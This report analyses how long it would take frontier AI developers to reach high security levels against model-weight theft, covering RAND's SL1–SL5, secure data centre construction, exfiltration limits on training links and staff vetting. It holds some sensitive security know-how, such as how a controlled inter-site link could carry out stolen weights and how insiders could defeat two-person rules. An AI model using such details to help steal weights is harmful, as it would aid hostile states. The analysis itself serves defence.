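# Lead times and sequencing of security upgrades at frontier AI developers

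## What has to be protected, and how far protection lags today

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Their security has become a public policy issue because a model that can help with cyberattacks or weapons would be dangerous if stolen, and because the best-equipped thieves work for states. Lead time is how long a protection takes to put in place, and sequencing is the order in which a developer must start protections so that all of them are ready when a dangerous model arrives.

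### Weights and insights

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. The research organisation RAND (2024), in the study that gave the field most of its security vocabulary, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the file avoids that expense, as well as the data collection and research behind the model. The thief still needs computers to run the model, at a cost RAND put below half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, which is the structure that determines how the weights are used, but the weights themselves may reveal it.

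A developer can change a leaked password or revoke a leaked signing key, but it cannot recall stolen model weights. The copy runs on the thief's machines, where the developer can neither monitor it nor switch it off. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres, points out that the thief can also strip out the safety training. By 2024, RAND had counted one known case, and arguably two, of a leading model leaking irreversibly, and pointed to press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral.

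The second thing worth stealing is know-how. Algorithmic insights, the methods a developer uses to build its models, can leak through code, documents or people. Thiergart called them much harder to secure than weights, since a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code. RAND makes a similar point about architecture, which an engineer can memorize and which many more staff need to know.

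The large size of model weights makes them easier to protect, but algorithmic insights don't have this advantage. One of RAND's suggested protections is a server that holds the weights and can send out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a one-terabyte model, a size some frontier models had already reached in 2024, would take about 285 years to leak. RAND advises developers to assume that the useful part is at least ten times smaller, because a thief can make do with lower-precision numbers or a portion of the file. A tenth of the file would still take about 28 years, while four kilobytes of code would get through in under a minute. RAND left algorithmic insights outside its scope, so a developer could score well on its security levels, which rate only the protection of weights, and still lose its methods.

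### Five levels, five attackers

RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should stop. It offers the list of measures for each level as a benchmark for calibration, not as a standard to certify against. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Some of what the benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, commercial security products |
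| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or opportunistic effort | Weights on servers only, outside penetration tests, a bug-bounty program |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying hard, an insider threat program, two independent security layers |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage for weights, hardware limits on output, a security team of about 100, four layers |
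| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special tamperproof hardware, armed guards, eight layers |

RAND counts a layer as independent if the security team expects it to hold even if every other layer has failed. RAND doubles the number of layers from two to four to eight to allow for attackers who have stocks of "zero-days", software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about.

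SL4 and SL5 differ mostly in how much priority a state gives the operation, not in which state is attacking. The same state may run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year and reserve the top type for a handful of targets. RAND describes the top type as comparable to up to 1,000 specialists in hacking, human intelligence and physical operations, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. They may spend years on one target, with a budget of up to $1 billion, and they use infrastructure and access that their state has developed over decades. In AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, takes the view that even a government-scale AI project would need SL5 only against a highly capable adversary with an AI project of its own, such as China.

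To define its security levels, RAND interviewed about 30 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and had the experts help score how feasible each one is for each class of attacker. It then assigned each security measure to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method that the measure blocks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 benchmark was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. A claim that a company is "at SL3" is therefore fairly meaningful, but a claim about what would get it to SL5 is much less certain.

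### Lead time and the protection gap

Lead time is the period between deciding to acquire a protection and having it work in daily use. Suppose a developer decides on 1 March to require hardware login keys and switches off the old logins on 1 May. The lead time is two months, even if staff spent only a few days on the work.

A quick win is a protection that existing staff can put in place within weeks or a few months on existing equipment. A 24-hour wait before any change to the code that handles the weights takes effect is probably one. The wait gives several people a chance to see the change and block it. RAND lists this measure under SL4, so a protection's level is a poor guide to how long it takes to put in place.

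Long-lead items are protections that a developer must start years ahead because nobody can rush them or add them at short notice. The data centre building is the clearest example. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a study of AI data centres that circulated in the White House, warned in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that dozens of sites could end up as "stranded assets" because no retrofit would make them secure enough. If Harris is right, part of the lead time for securing those sites had already begun when someone chose the location and poured the concrete.

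The protection gap is the period in which a capability exists but the security judged necessary for it does not. If a developer decides on a protection at date *s*, the lead time is *L*, and the capability arrives at date *c*, then

gap = *s* + *L* − *c*, or zero if that is negative.

If a developer decides on an upgrade at the start of 2027, the lead time is five years and a dangerous capability arrives at the start of 2029, the gap is three years. Deciding a year earlier, cutting the lead time by a year or delaying the capability by a year would each shorten the gap by one year. Nobody knows the capability date, *c*, in advance.

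### Where the leading developers stand

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Reuters relayed the story but said it could not independently verify it. Brianna Rosen, who worked on the White House National Security Council and has since examined security at both developers, said that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

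Anthropic disputed the characterisation and said that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair objection to the precision of the rating, since an outsider can miss undisclosed controls as well as weaknesses. It is a weaker objection to the general picture, because Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, as Faisal relays it, puts sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel zero-day chains out of scope for its current safeguards. SL3 should stop insiders, so "just below SL3" seems reasonable given what the company has conceded.

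An older estimate is similar. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the cross-industry SL5 Task Force, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some still much lower. Thiergart called this a personal estimate and noted that no company states its level publicly. The two estimates come from different people using different methods, and the later one covers only two companies, so they can't be used to measure the rate of progress. Taken at face value, though, they suggest that the leading developers advanced less than one level in eighteen months.

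Staying at the same security level also takes work, because the levels are defined by the attackers they should stop, and attackers improve. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that in September 2026 researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude model. Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026) describes the break-in as part of a bug-hunting program, so it is a sign of a working SL2 practice as well as a weakness. Breaking into a company's systems is also far short of stealing terabytes of weights. Still, if three people with a commercial model can do what used to take a larger team, controls that stopped criminal groups in 2024 may not stop them now.

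Rosen says it would help to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers, and restrict what employees can access, which is close to RAND's upper benchmarks. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could also slow the development of new models. That risk gives companies a reason to postpone them. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the developers could do a lot more and should be required to.

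### Years against months

RAND lists eight urgent recommendations, including centralising all copies of the weights, cutting the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces, and starting an insider threat program. It considers most of these "feasible to achieve within about a year given prioritization". RAND says the measures needed against the most capable states "may take significant time (e.g., five years)" to develop and deploy. Examples include physical limits on bandwidth, new hardware that runs a model without ever releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research. In its conclusion, RAND says only that some SL5 efforts "may require years to implement".

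The widely cited five-year figure needs some care, because RAND gave it as a parenthetical example and did not derive it from a schedule of tasks. RAND's SL4 and SL5 benchmarks attach no durations to individual measures, but they do give reasons to expect a long wait. RAND knew of no existing version of the special hardware, judged SL5 "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. It also doubted that anyone would develop the necessary measures unless somebody actively asked for them, which would mean that the lead time starts only with a request.

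Developers' progress since 2024 offers a rough test of the one-year figure. RAND published its eight urgent recommendations, most of which correspond to measures in the SL3 benchmark, in the first half of that year. About two and a half years later, the two best-known developers were reportedly still at or just below SL3. The estimate may have been too optimistic, but it seems at least as likely that its condition, "given prioritization", was not met. Either way, RAND's durations describe what a company could do if it tried hard, so planners have reason to hesitate before using them to forecast what companies will do.

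The SL5 Task Force wants US developers to have the option of deploying SL5 within three years of May 2025. Thiergart thought the infrastructure work needed to happen in one to two years, because human-level AI might be less than two years off. This shorter figure is based on when the protection will be needed, so it isn't evidence that anyone can do the work that fast. Thiergart also thought the effort was probably about three years late.

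Analysts expect top-level protection to take years, while models change in months. In May 2025, Thiergart called it a new milestone that someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Faisal reports that eighteen months later, on 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A five-year program that began the day RAND published its study would not finish until 2029.

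RAND usually advises developers to have mature versions of one level's controls before spending heavily on the next, because cost and effort rise steeply at higher levels. But if a developer must climb several levels within a few years, RAND suggests identifying the higher-level measures that cannot be done quickly and starting them while work on the lower levels continues.

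## Building secure facilities

RAND's advice to start the slowest measures early applies above all to buildings. Nevo writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing data centre can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Planners therefore have to base their schedule estimates on ordinary AI data centres and on SCIFs (sensitive compartmented information facilities), the rooms and buildings where US agencies and their contractors handle secret intelligence.

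SCIFs range from the size of a shipping container to a whole building and cost roughly $350 to $1,000 per square foot, according to Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. They all follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2010). Builders work from a longer companion document, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021).

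In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft standard for AI developers with a facility section that adapts ICD 705. Its rules are meant to protect the developer's most capable models and its secrets instead of classified information, and they use the company's own vetting in place of government clearances. The company's chief security officer or site security manager approves the finished building, whereas a government official approves a SCIF under ICD 705.

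### What the building needs

The draft divides a site into Red Zones and Black Zones. Any system with a network path to protected models or secrets must be in a Red Zone, which is a physically hardened area. Systems in Black Zones have no such path. The protected network also contains Weight Enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that can read the weights directly. The network plan therefore determines how much hardened floor space the developer must build, including office space. If the developer later decides to connect a research team in San Francisco, that team's office must become a Red Zone too, which requires another construction project.

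A Red Zone needs walls, a floor and a ceiling that form one continuous barrier. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's standard wall has three layers of wallboard on studs, with sealant at the top and bottom, and it runs from the true floor to the true ceiling. If the wall must also resist a break-in, builders add plywood, or steel mesh fixed to the studs every six inches. Floors and ceilings must meet the same standards. In a working data centre, pipes, ducts and cables often fill the space above the ceiling panels and below the raised floor, so builders who complete the barrier later have to move or work around them.

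Shielding is harder still. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio signals and leaves traces on its power supply, and an attacker nearby can sometimes reconstruct data from them. TEMPEST is the US government's name for this problem and the defences against it. The Society of American Military Engineers (2026) lists the main defences: metal shielding, waveguides (openings that let air through but block radio waves), grounding, non-conductive breaks in pipes, filters on power lines, and separation of cables that carry secrets from those that don't. Each pipe or cable that crosses the shield needs treatment, because one untreated pipe can carry a signal out. In the plywood version of the wall, the foil goes between the plywood and the wallboard, so adding it later means taking the wall apart. DAVIS Construction (2025), a US builder, gives a target of 40 decibels, which lets through at most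 one ten-thousandth of a signal's power. Such a target is probably harder to meet in an AI data centre than in an office, because far more power and cooling lines cross the data centre's boundary.

Thiergart and colleagues require a protected distribution system, a hardened conduit with tamper alarms, for all cables that carry Weight Enclave traffic out of a Red Zone, even if the traffic is encrypted. Ordinary SCIFs need one only for unencrypted traffic. A developer who adds the conduit between two buildings late will probably have to dig up the ground.

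Every entrance to a Red Zone needs a vestibule with two sets of interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an authorised person. A vestibule takes up floor space, and adding one late means cutting into a finished shielded wall. Machines that process protected models also go into shielded racks, which add a second barrier inside the shielded walls. Fitting the racks later would mean taking working machines out of service and probably redesigning their cooling.

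The Task Force has not settled some expensive details: how much shielding the racks need, and whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Which parts of ICD 705 apply also depends on what the developer wants to protect. Soundproofing does little for weights, which are too large to read aloud, but it matters for algorithmic insights, which people discuss. A developer has to decide whether it is protecting both before it builds the walls.

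### From decision to first use

ICD 705 sets the order of the work but not a timetable. Most published durations come from builders, property advisers and lawyers, who have an interest in persuading clients to start early. Nearly all of these durations are for facilities much smaller than an AI data centre.

The security work starts with the choice of site. Alarm rules require a response within 5 minutes where secret material is stored in the open and within 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. Running servers seem closer to the first case, so a remote site probably needs its own guards. If a site already has outer layers of security, such as a fence or a controlled building, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center allows the official who accredits a SCIF to relax some construction requirements and extend the response time to 15 minutes. It also tells planners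 to find out who occupies the neighbouring buildings. A developer that chose its land only for cheap power may have to spend more on walls and guards.

Security design comes next. In a government project, the accrediting official must approve the concept, the construction security plan and the final design before construction starts, and must approve the security plan before anyone awards the construction contract. A TEMPEST specialist reviews the drawings to decide which countermeasures the building needs. This stage overlaps with ordinary architectural work, but a developer that finishes its drawings before consulting the specialist may have to redraw them.

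Workforce rules then limit who can build. The specifications recommend US companies using US citizens. They also permit non-citizens such as lawful permanent residents if the accrediting official ensures that the project takes extra precautions. Site controls may include identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections. Special materials can also delay the work. Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* gives lead times of months to a year for sound-rated doors, waveguides, radio-blocking foil and power filters. Adamo, which builds secure facilities, warns that a design change can restart the wait for these materials.

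Before certification, an outside firm measures the shielding across the required frequencies, and inspectors check seams, grounding and workmanship. They can test the complete barrier only after the walls, doors and pipe openings are finished, so a mistake made early in construction may not be found until near the end.

Estimates of the time needed for accreditation, the official approval to operate, vary widely. Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore (2025), in *Leasing SCIF Space*, put it at 12 to 18 months on its own. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* gives 12 to 24 months or longer for planning, construction and accreditation together. Bryan Construction reports reviews of up to seven months at the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Adamo's *How to cross the finish line with your SCIF or SAPF project* gives a range from a few weeks to a few years. These figures may be measured from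 different starting points. NAVFAC (2022), the US Navy's construction command, treats accreditation as beginning in the planning phase, so 12 to 18 months could include much of the design and construction, while seven months covers only the agency's review. A facility with interim accreditation can start operating before final approval.

A developer that accredits its own building avoids the government queue but loses the outside check. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance. Self-accreditation may also rule out government accreditation later. Adamo's *An overview of what's required* notes that a room built to the full specification is still not a SCIF without a government sponsor, and Adamo's *A look at the build-on-risk model* reports that the government is less and less willing to accredit facilities that are already built.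 A developer that might later want government accreditation should probably involve an official before it designs anything.

Equipment installation is the last stage. Under the SL5 draft, staff inspect critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Once the Red Zone is active, anyone without the highest company clearance, including the vendor's technicians, needs a continuous escort. Installing the servers before activation would be quicker but would give more people access to machines that will later hold the weights.

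The Task Force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. Adamo finds that even the smallest SCIF project very rarely gets from bidding to move-in in less than six months. The six-month goal is therefore realistic only if the hardened building is already built when the developer decides to activate SL5.

### Whether security lengthens the schedule

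Ordinary AI data centres also take a long time to build, mainly because of electrical equipment. Jhaveri argues in *The AI data center bill of materials* that power usually determines the schedule, even though the chips cost more. The table compares Jhaveri's approximate figures, converted from weeks, with the SCIF estimate. Switchgear is equipment that switches and protects high-voltage circuits.

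| Item | Approximate lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| AI servers | 2 to 4 months | Jhaveri |
| Switchgear | 10 to 18 months | Jhaveri |
| Large power transformers | 18 to 48 months | Jhaveri |
| SCIF planning, construction and accreditation | 12 to 24 months or longer | Cushman & Wakefield |

The connection to the grid comes on top of this and depends on the local utility and on permits.

If a developer orders a transformer and starts the security work on the same day, the security work will probably finish before the transformer arrives. At worst, the transformer takes 18 months and the secure building takes 24, so security adds six months. If the transformer takes four years, security adds no delay. On these figures, most of the security work on a new site can be done while the developer would be waiting for power anyway.

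The lead time depends on whether security design and transformer procurement run in parallel. If, for illustration, design takes six months and the transformer takes 30, a developer that finishes the design before ordering the transformer waits 36 months, while one that orders it at once waits 30. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center wants planners to coordinate security plans with the accrediting official before they order materials or sign contracts. But because a transformer normally stands outside the hardened area, a developer that acts as its own accrediting authority could reasonably order it on the first day. The developer would still need to consider security when choosing the site.

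The SCIF figure is also the least reliable in the table, because nobody knows how the 12 to 24 months for a secure office or workshop would scale up to halls full of liquid-cooled servers. A developer that already has transformers and a grid connection has much less waiting time in which to do the security work, so that work could well determine the opening date.

Transformer lead times also make the Task Force's target tight for a new site built from scratch. A transformer ordered in early December 2026 would arrive between June 2028 and December 2030. The earliest delivery would leave some time for installation and testing before 2029, but the latest would miss the target by about two years, not counting the time needed to connect servers.

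### New building or retrofit

An existing data centre already has power, so the developer has no waiting period in which to do the security work and must close at least part of the site during construction. Stolley and colleagues say that tenants cannot occupy a SCIF during the kind of renovation that heavier shielding requires, and that a retrofit may cost more than a complete rebuild because it alters the walls and internal structure. Jhaveri estimates that an idle high-end cluster can cost six figures a day, and a very large one seven figures. At an illustrative $1 million a day, closing a cluster for a year would cost $365 million, excluding the building work.

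The developer could reduce this cost by converting one hall at a time. The government specifications allow renovation beside working areas, with barriers between the builders and the operations. Converting in stages seems more promising for a campus with several separate buildings than for a single large hall, where the shield has to enclose everything at once. Edouard Harris's warning about "stranded assets" may therefore be right only for some sites.

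Uncertainty about the rules makes the comparison harder. The Security Industry Association's *Modernizing the Secure Area* (2026) reports that a January 2025 memo required all US SCIFs to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Later in 2025, Stolley and colleagues described a rewritten ICD 705 with much heavier shielding, under which many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. But Cushman & Wakefield later reported that a memo of 4 May 2026 withdrew the compliance plans contractors had built around the 2028 date. By its account, the existing specifications still apply, and a coming revision will not exempt facilities already in use. A developer designing a building now should probably allow for the heavier shielding anyway, because adding foil to a wall during construction is far cheaper than opening the wall two years later.

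A developer could also rent space that somebody else has secured. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports a plan to run CoreWeave's commercial AI cloud inside data centres that already have SCIF accreditation. The customers are US intelligence and defence agencies, so it is unclear whether a private developer could use such space for its own training. SCIF accreditation also doesn't supply the Weight Enclaves or the limits on outgoing data that the SL5 draft adds. For offices, portable SCIFs may help. *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026) reports that the US Defense Department plans to produce about 50 of them. According to the government specifications, a manufacturer's promise that a unit will be accredited without modification may not be accurate.

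### A pilot before the full site

Nevo thinks a highly secure AI data centre is unlikely to be built without US government support. Companies bear only part of the harm from a theft, and a company that spends heavily on security alone may fall behind its competitors. Nevo proposes that the government proceed in three steps.

The first step is a feasibility study by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, a US government body) and the Departments of Defense and Energy. They would assess which existing government and commercial sites could be retrofitted, and work out construction requirements, legal authorities and operating models. Next, one of the two departments would fund or build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train new ones from scratch. Staff would learn to operate under the restrictions, and engineers would find design mistakes while they are still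 cheap to fix. The pilots could also house a model in an emergency if it turns out to be dangerous after training. The last step is a full-scale site, which the government would own and run with private partners, much as the Department of Energy does with its national laboratories. Nevo estimates that this would take "tens of billions in funding".

Nevo does not break that figure down. For comparison, MOCA Services' *NSA Data Center* gives a construction budget of about $1.5 billion for the National Security Agency's data centre in Utah. The project shows that the government can build a large data centre for secret work. However, the two sums may not cover the same things, because a military construction budget pays mainly for the building.

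Starting small makes sense because much is unknown about shielding and cooling at this scale, but it takes time. Nevo wants the wider security program to deliver within two to three years, and would begin the full-scale site only after successful pilots. If a pilot takes 18 months, the middle of the SCIF range, and the full site then waits at least 18 months for a transformer, that adds up to at least three years, not counting the feasibility study. The government could save time by choosing the large site and ordering its electrical equipment while the pilot is still under construction. It would risk some money on a site that might need changes, but transformers and land are among the parts that the pilot is least likely to affect.

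Pilots that only run models would also not test how to limit outgoing data during training, which is harder. A model that answers questions sends out small amounts of text, so a tight limit causes little trouble, but training can require machines to exchange enormous amounts of data, sometimes between sites.

### One site or several

Official guidance has not resolved this problem. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first public draft of SP 800-239, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was open for comment from 27 July to 25 September 2026. It covers only the computing environment (access, management, computation and storage) and leaves the perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. Compliance is voluntary for private companies, though *A New Framework for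 AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that NIST publications often end up in government contracts.

Developers have little else to follow for the building itself. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the common standards and found that they rarely recommend enough protection against electromagnetic leakage outside classified settings. Work has begun on "AI705", an adaptation of ICD 705 for AI data centres. NIST's program for a July workshop (2026) lists a talk on it by Luis Cosio of the SL5 Task Force.

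The NIST draft warns about training that spans several data centres, because attackers can intercept the traffic between them. Thiergart and colleagues' stricter draft requires each Weight Enclave to sit in one facility and prohibits direct network connections between enclaves. Anything larger than the limit on outgoing data must travel on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by courier.

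This rule conflicts with multi-site training. Each site processes part of the data and calculates adjustments to the weights, called gradients, which the sites then combine. There is roughly one adjustment for each weight, so without compression the exchange is about as large as the model. If the sites training a one-terabyte model combine their results once a day, the link must carry a terabyte a day, about 100,000 times the cap of 400 kilobytes an hour that RAND suggested. A thief who controlled the link could remove the whole model in a day. Compressing the exchange a hundredfold would lengthen the theft to 100 days, which is still far too short to rely on.

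The Task Force suggests one speculative way round this, which is to use reinforcement learning, where a model improves by trial and reward, and have couriers carry the gradients between sites once a day. This would not work for training methods that combine results every few seconds. The alternative is to permit a fast link and rely on encryption, using two devices from different suppliers in series. Thiergart and colleagues already allow this between sites in the less sensitive part of the network, but they are unsure that it would withstand an attack by a state. The data limit is meant to protect the weights even if every other defence fails, and a fast link would remove that protection. The National Security Agency's December 2026 warning about cryptographic systems gives more reason to be wary of depending on the encryption.

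Keeping to a single site also adds time. All the electricity for training must reach one place, which probably requires more large transformers and a bigger grid connection, the slowest items in an ordinary project. A developer that spreads its capacity over several sites before the Task Force settles the question may find that none is large enough to train a protected model on its own.

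## Vetting, clearing and hiring people

Hardening a building does little to stop an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service. The US government uses security clearances to screen the people who handle its secrets. An AI developer that wants similar assurance about its staff must either gain access to that system or set up its own screening.

### How a US clearance works

Before a person can apply for a clearance, a federal agency or a company with classified work must sponsor them by stating that a particular job requires access to classified information. The person then fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a long questionnaire that asks about homes, jobs, foreign contacts and travel, debts, drug use and arrests, often going back ten years. These steps make up the initiation stage.

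The next step is a background investigation. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) performs about 95% of federal background investigations, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. Investigators check police, credit and employment records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know the applicant.

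An adjudicator then weighs the findings under the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover concerns such as foreign influence, money problems and criminal conduct. A relative abroad or an old debt doesn't automatically lead to refusal. After approval, the person is subject to continuous vetting, in which automated checks search records for new problems as long as they hold the clearance. This replaces reinvestigation every five years or so, which DCSA ended almost entirely in June 2026.

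A private developer can't just request clearances for its researchers, because model weights are not classified and most of the researchers do no classified work. Department of Defense rules for contractor staff define an applicant as someone who needs classified information for the job. The company also needs a facility clearance, which involves an examination of whether foreign owners could influence it. DCSA aims to finish 90% of these examinations within 14 days of receiving the paperwork, but a developer with large foreign investors may also have to change its governance. A developer with a government contract can get clearances only for the staff who work on that contract.

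Under the same Department of Defense rules, immigrants who are not US citizens can hold only a "limited access authorization", not a full clearance.

### How long it takes

DCSA's latest times for contractor staff come from a presentation that ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in September 2026.

| Stage | Top Secret (average days) | Secret (average days) |
|---|---|---|
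| Initiation | 20 | 21 |
| Investigation | 97 | 59 |
| Adjudication | 126 | 117 |
| Total | 243 | 197 |

Adjudication takes longer than investigation at both levels, so hiring more investigators would not shorten most of the wait. Eight months is still short compared with the 18 to 48 months it can take to get a large transformer. If a developer had a sponsor and an eligible workforce, clearances would probably not determine when a new site could open.

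These figures are averages over all cases. Until this year DCSA usually published the average for the fastest 90% of cases, which leaves out the worst delays. On that older measure, ClearanceJobs' *How long does it take to get a clearance* (2026) gave 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, so part of the apparent slowdown since then comes from the new method. Earlier figures are less reliable. GAO checked timeliness data from 2024 and found 86% of the statistics inaccurate, a third of them by 20% or more. Much of what agencies told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 understated the actual times.

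Across the whole government, the trend is better. Alissa Czyz, a GAO director, told Congress that the fastest 90% of Top Secret cases averaged 206 days in early 2025, against a goal of 114 days (Czyz (2026), in *Personnel Vetting*). A year later, the average for high-risk positions, which include Top Secret, was 148 days, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, an interagency body that oversees vetting reform. The council's goal is now 75 days.

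After a few quick checks, such as fingerprints, an agency can make a preliminary determination that lets a person start work before the final decision. The council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* estimates that about 80% of workers start this way, though only about half of agencies supplied data. A developer could do the same with new hires, as long as it keeps them away from the weights until the full check is complete.

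### How fast a backlog can shrink

The queue of unfinished investigations peaked at about 725,000 in spring 2018 and fell to about 200,000 by early 2020. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Transition Report* (2025) describes cutting the queue as the first task of Trusted Workforce 2.0, the government's overhaul of personnel vetting. ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, reported that the average processing time for Top Secret clearances fell from 305 days to 135 within about a year.

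By September 2024 the queue was back up to 259,000. DCSA then cut it to 100,696 by the end of March 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for that quarter. Three months later it had grown again, to 121,000 in the council's main report and over 152,000 in the supplement, which may count more types of case. The council attributes the growth to new demand from the military and other agencies, and to a large number of continuous vetting alerts that investigators have to follow up.

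The first reduction removed roughly 25,000 cases a month and the second about 9,000. Both times the government cleared well over half the backlog in less than two years. That is encouraging for a developer that expects a single large wave of vetting, but less so for one that needs the queue to stay short.

New software contributed little to the recent reduction. ExecutiveGov reports that DCSA credited a "tiger team" of its own staff, which looked for steps to streamline. The replacement IT system, National Background Investigation Services, is about eight years late. The Defense Department began work on it in 2016, after hackers stole personal records, including vetting files, on more than 22 million people. It planned to finish in 2019, paused development in early 2024, and now aims for September 2027. Czyz puts spending on the new and old systems at $2.4 billion through fiscal year 2024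 and expects another $2.2 billion by 2031. Largely because of these delays, the completion date for the whole reform has slipped from 2026 to 2028.

Czyz also found that the program has never identified its critical path, the chain of dependent tasks that determines the earliest possible finish date. Program officials replied that defining one would misrepresent how they work. A developer in a hurry would probably do better to simplify its checks and hire people to carry them out than to wait for a new platform.

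AI might speed up background checks. In *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026), a DCSA official describes using AI for small decisions that then go to a human. The published averages do not yet show the whole process shrinking from months to hours.

### What a surge does to the wait

A developer that vets its own staff would also face a queue. Suppose it has ten investigators who each complete five cases a month, for a total of 50. Hiring adds 45 cases a month, and 50 cases are already waiting. An applicant's wait is the number of cases in the queue divided by the number completed each month, so a new applicant would wait one month.

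The developer then decides to move to a higher security level, and 600 existing employees need deeper checks at once. The queue is now 650 cases long, and the last person in it waits 13 months. New hires use up 45 of the 50 monthly completions, so the queue shrinks by only five cases a month, and getting back to a one-month wait takes ten years.

Hiring ten more investigators helps, but if recruiting and training them takes six months, the existing team finishes only 300 cases in that time. The larger team then finishes the other 350 in three and a half months, at 100 a month. The last employee waits nine and a half months, which is too long for the SL5 Task Force's goal of activating SL5 within six months of the decision. To meet that goal, the developer would need about 22 trained investigators on the first day.

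Starting two years early is much cheaper, because spreading the 600 employees evenly over 24 months adds 25 cases a month, which a team of 14 can handle.

DCSA conducts around 2 million investigations a year, according to Czyz, so 10,000 AI staff would add only half a percent, although many of those 2 million are simpler than a Top Secret case. AI developers are outside the federal system mainly because of its rules on sponsorship and citizenship, not because of a shortage of investigators.

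### The private substitute

The SL5 draft standard (Thiergart et al.) assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access the job gives to protected models and critical systems. The levels range from SenL-1, for ordinary corporate access, to SenL-5, for custodians of the model weights.

| Level | Vetting | What employees agree to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | A private version of the SF-86 | Non-disclosure and monitoring |
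| SenL-3 | The same | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also verified interviews with the employee and references | Also two-person approval, and giving notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | The same as SenL-4 | Also special custodian rules, and restrictions after leaving |

The private SF-86 asks for much the same information as the government form, but the developer can check the answers only against sources it can lawfully access. It rescreens employees every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. Monitoring also increases with the level, from periodic criminal checks to close tracking of what custodians do on restricted systems. The developer also has to protect the completed forms, which would be worth stealing because they list each employee's debts, relatives and foreign contacts.

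Two-person rules limit what a single traitor can do. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, must authorize any operation on the weights, and software can enforce this by giving each person only part of a cryptographic key. If, say, one custodian in 100 secretly worked for a foreign state, both members of a random pair of custodians would be compromised about once in 10,000 pairings. The real risk would be higher, because a state that recruits one custodian will try to recruit a partner, though rotating the pairs makes this harder. Two-person rules protect algorithmic insights much less, because one person can memorize them.

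The draft may also require far more SenL-5 staff than its description of the role suggests. Only SenL-5 staff may be in a Red Zone without an escort. If 300 researchers work in one and each escort can watch five of them, the developer needs 60 escorts on duty at once. Otherwise it must put most of the researchers through SenL-5 vetting, including people who never touch the weights. A developer should choose between escorts and wider vetting early, because the choice determines how many investigators it needs.

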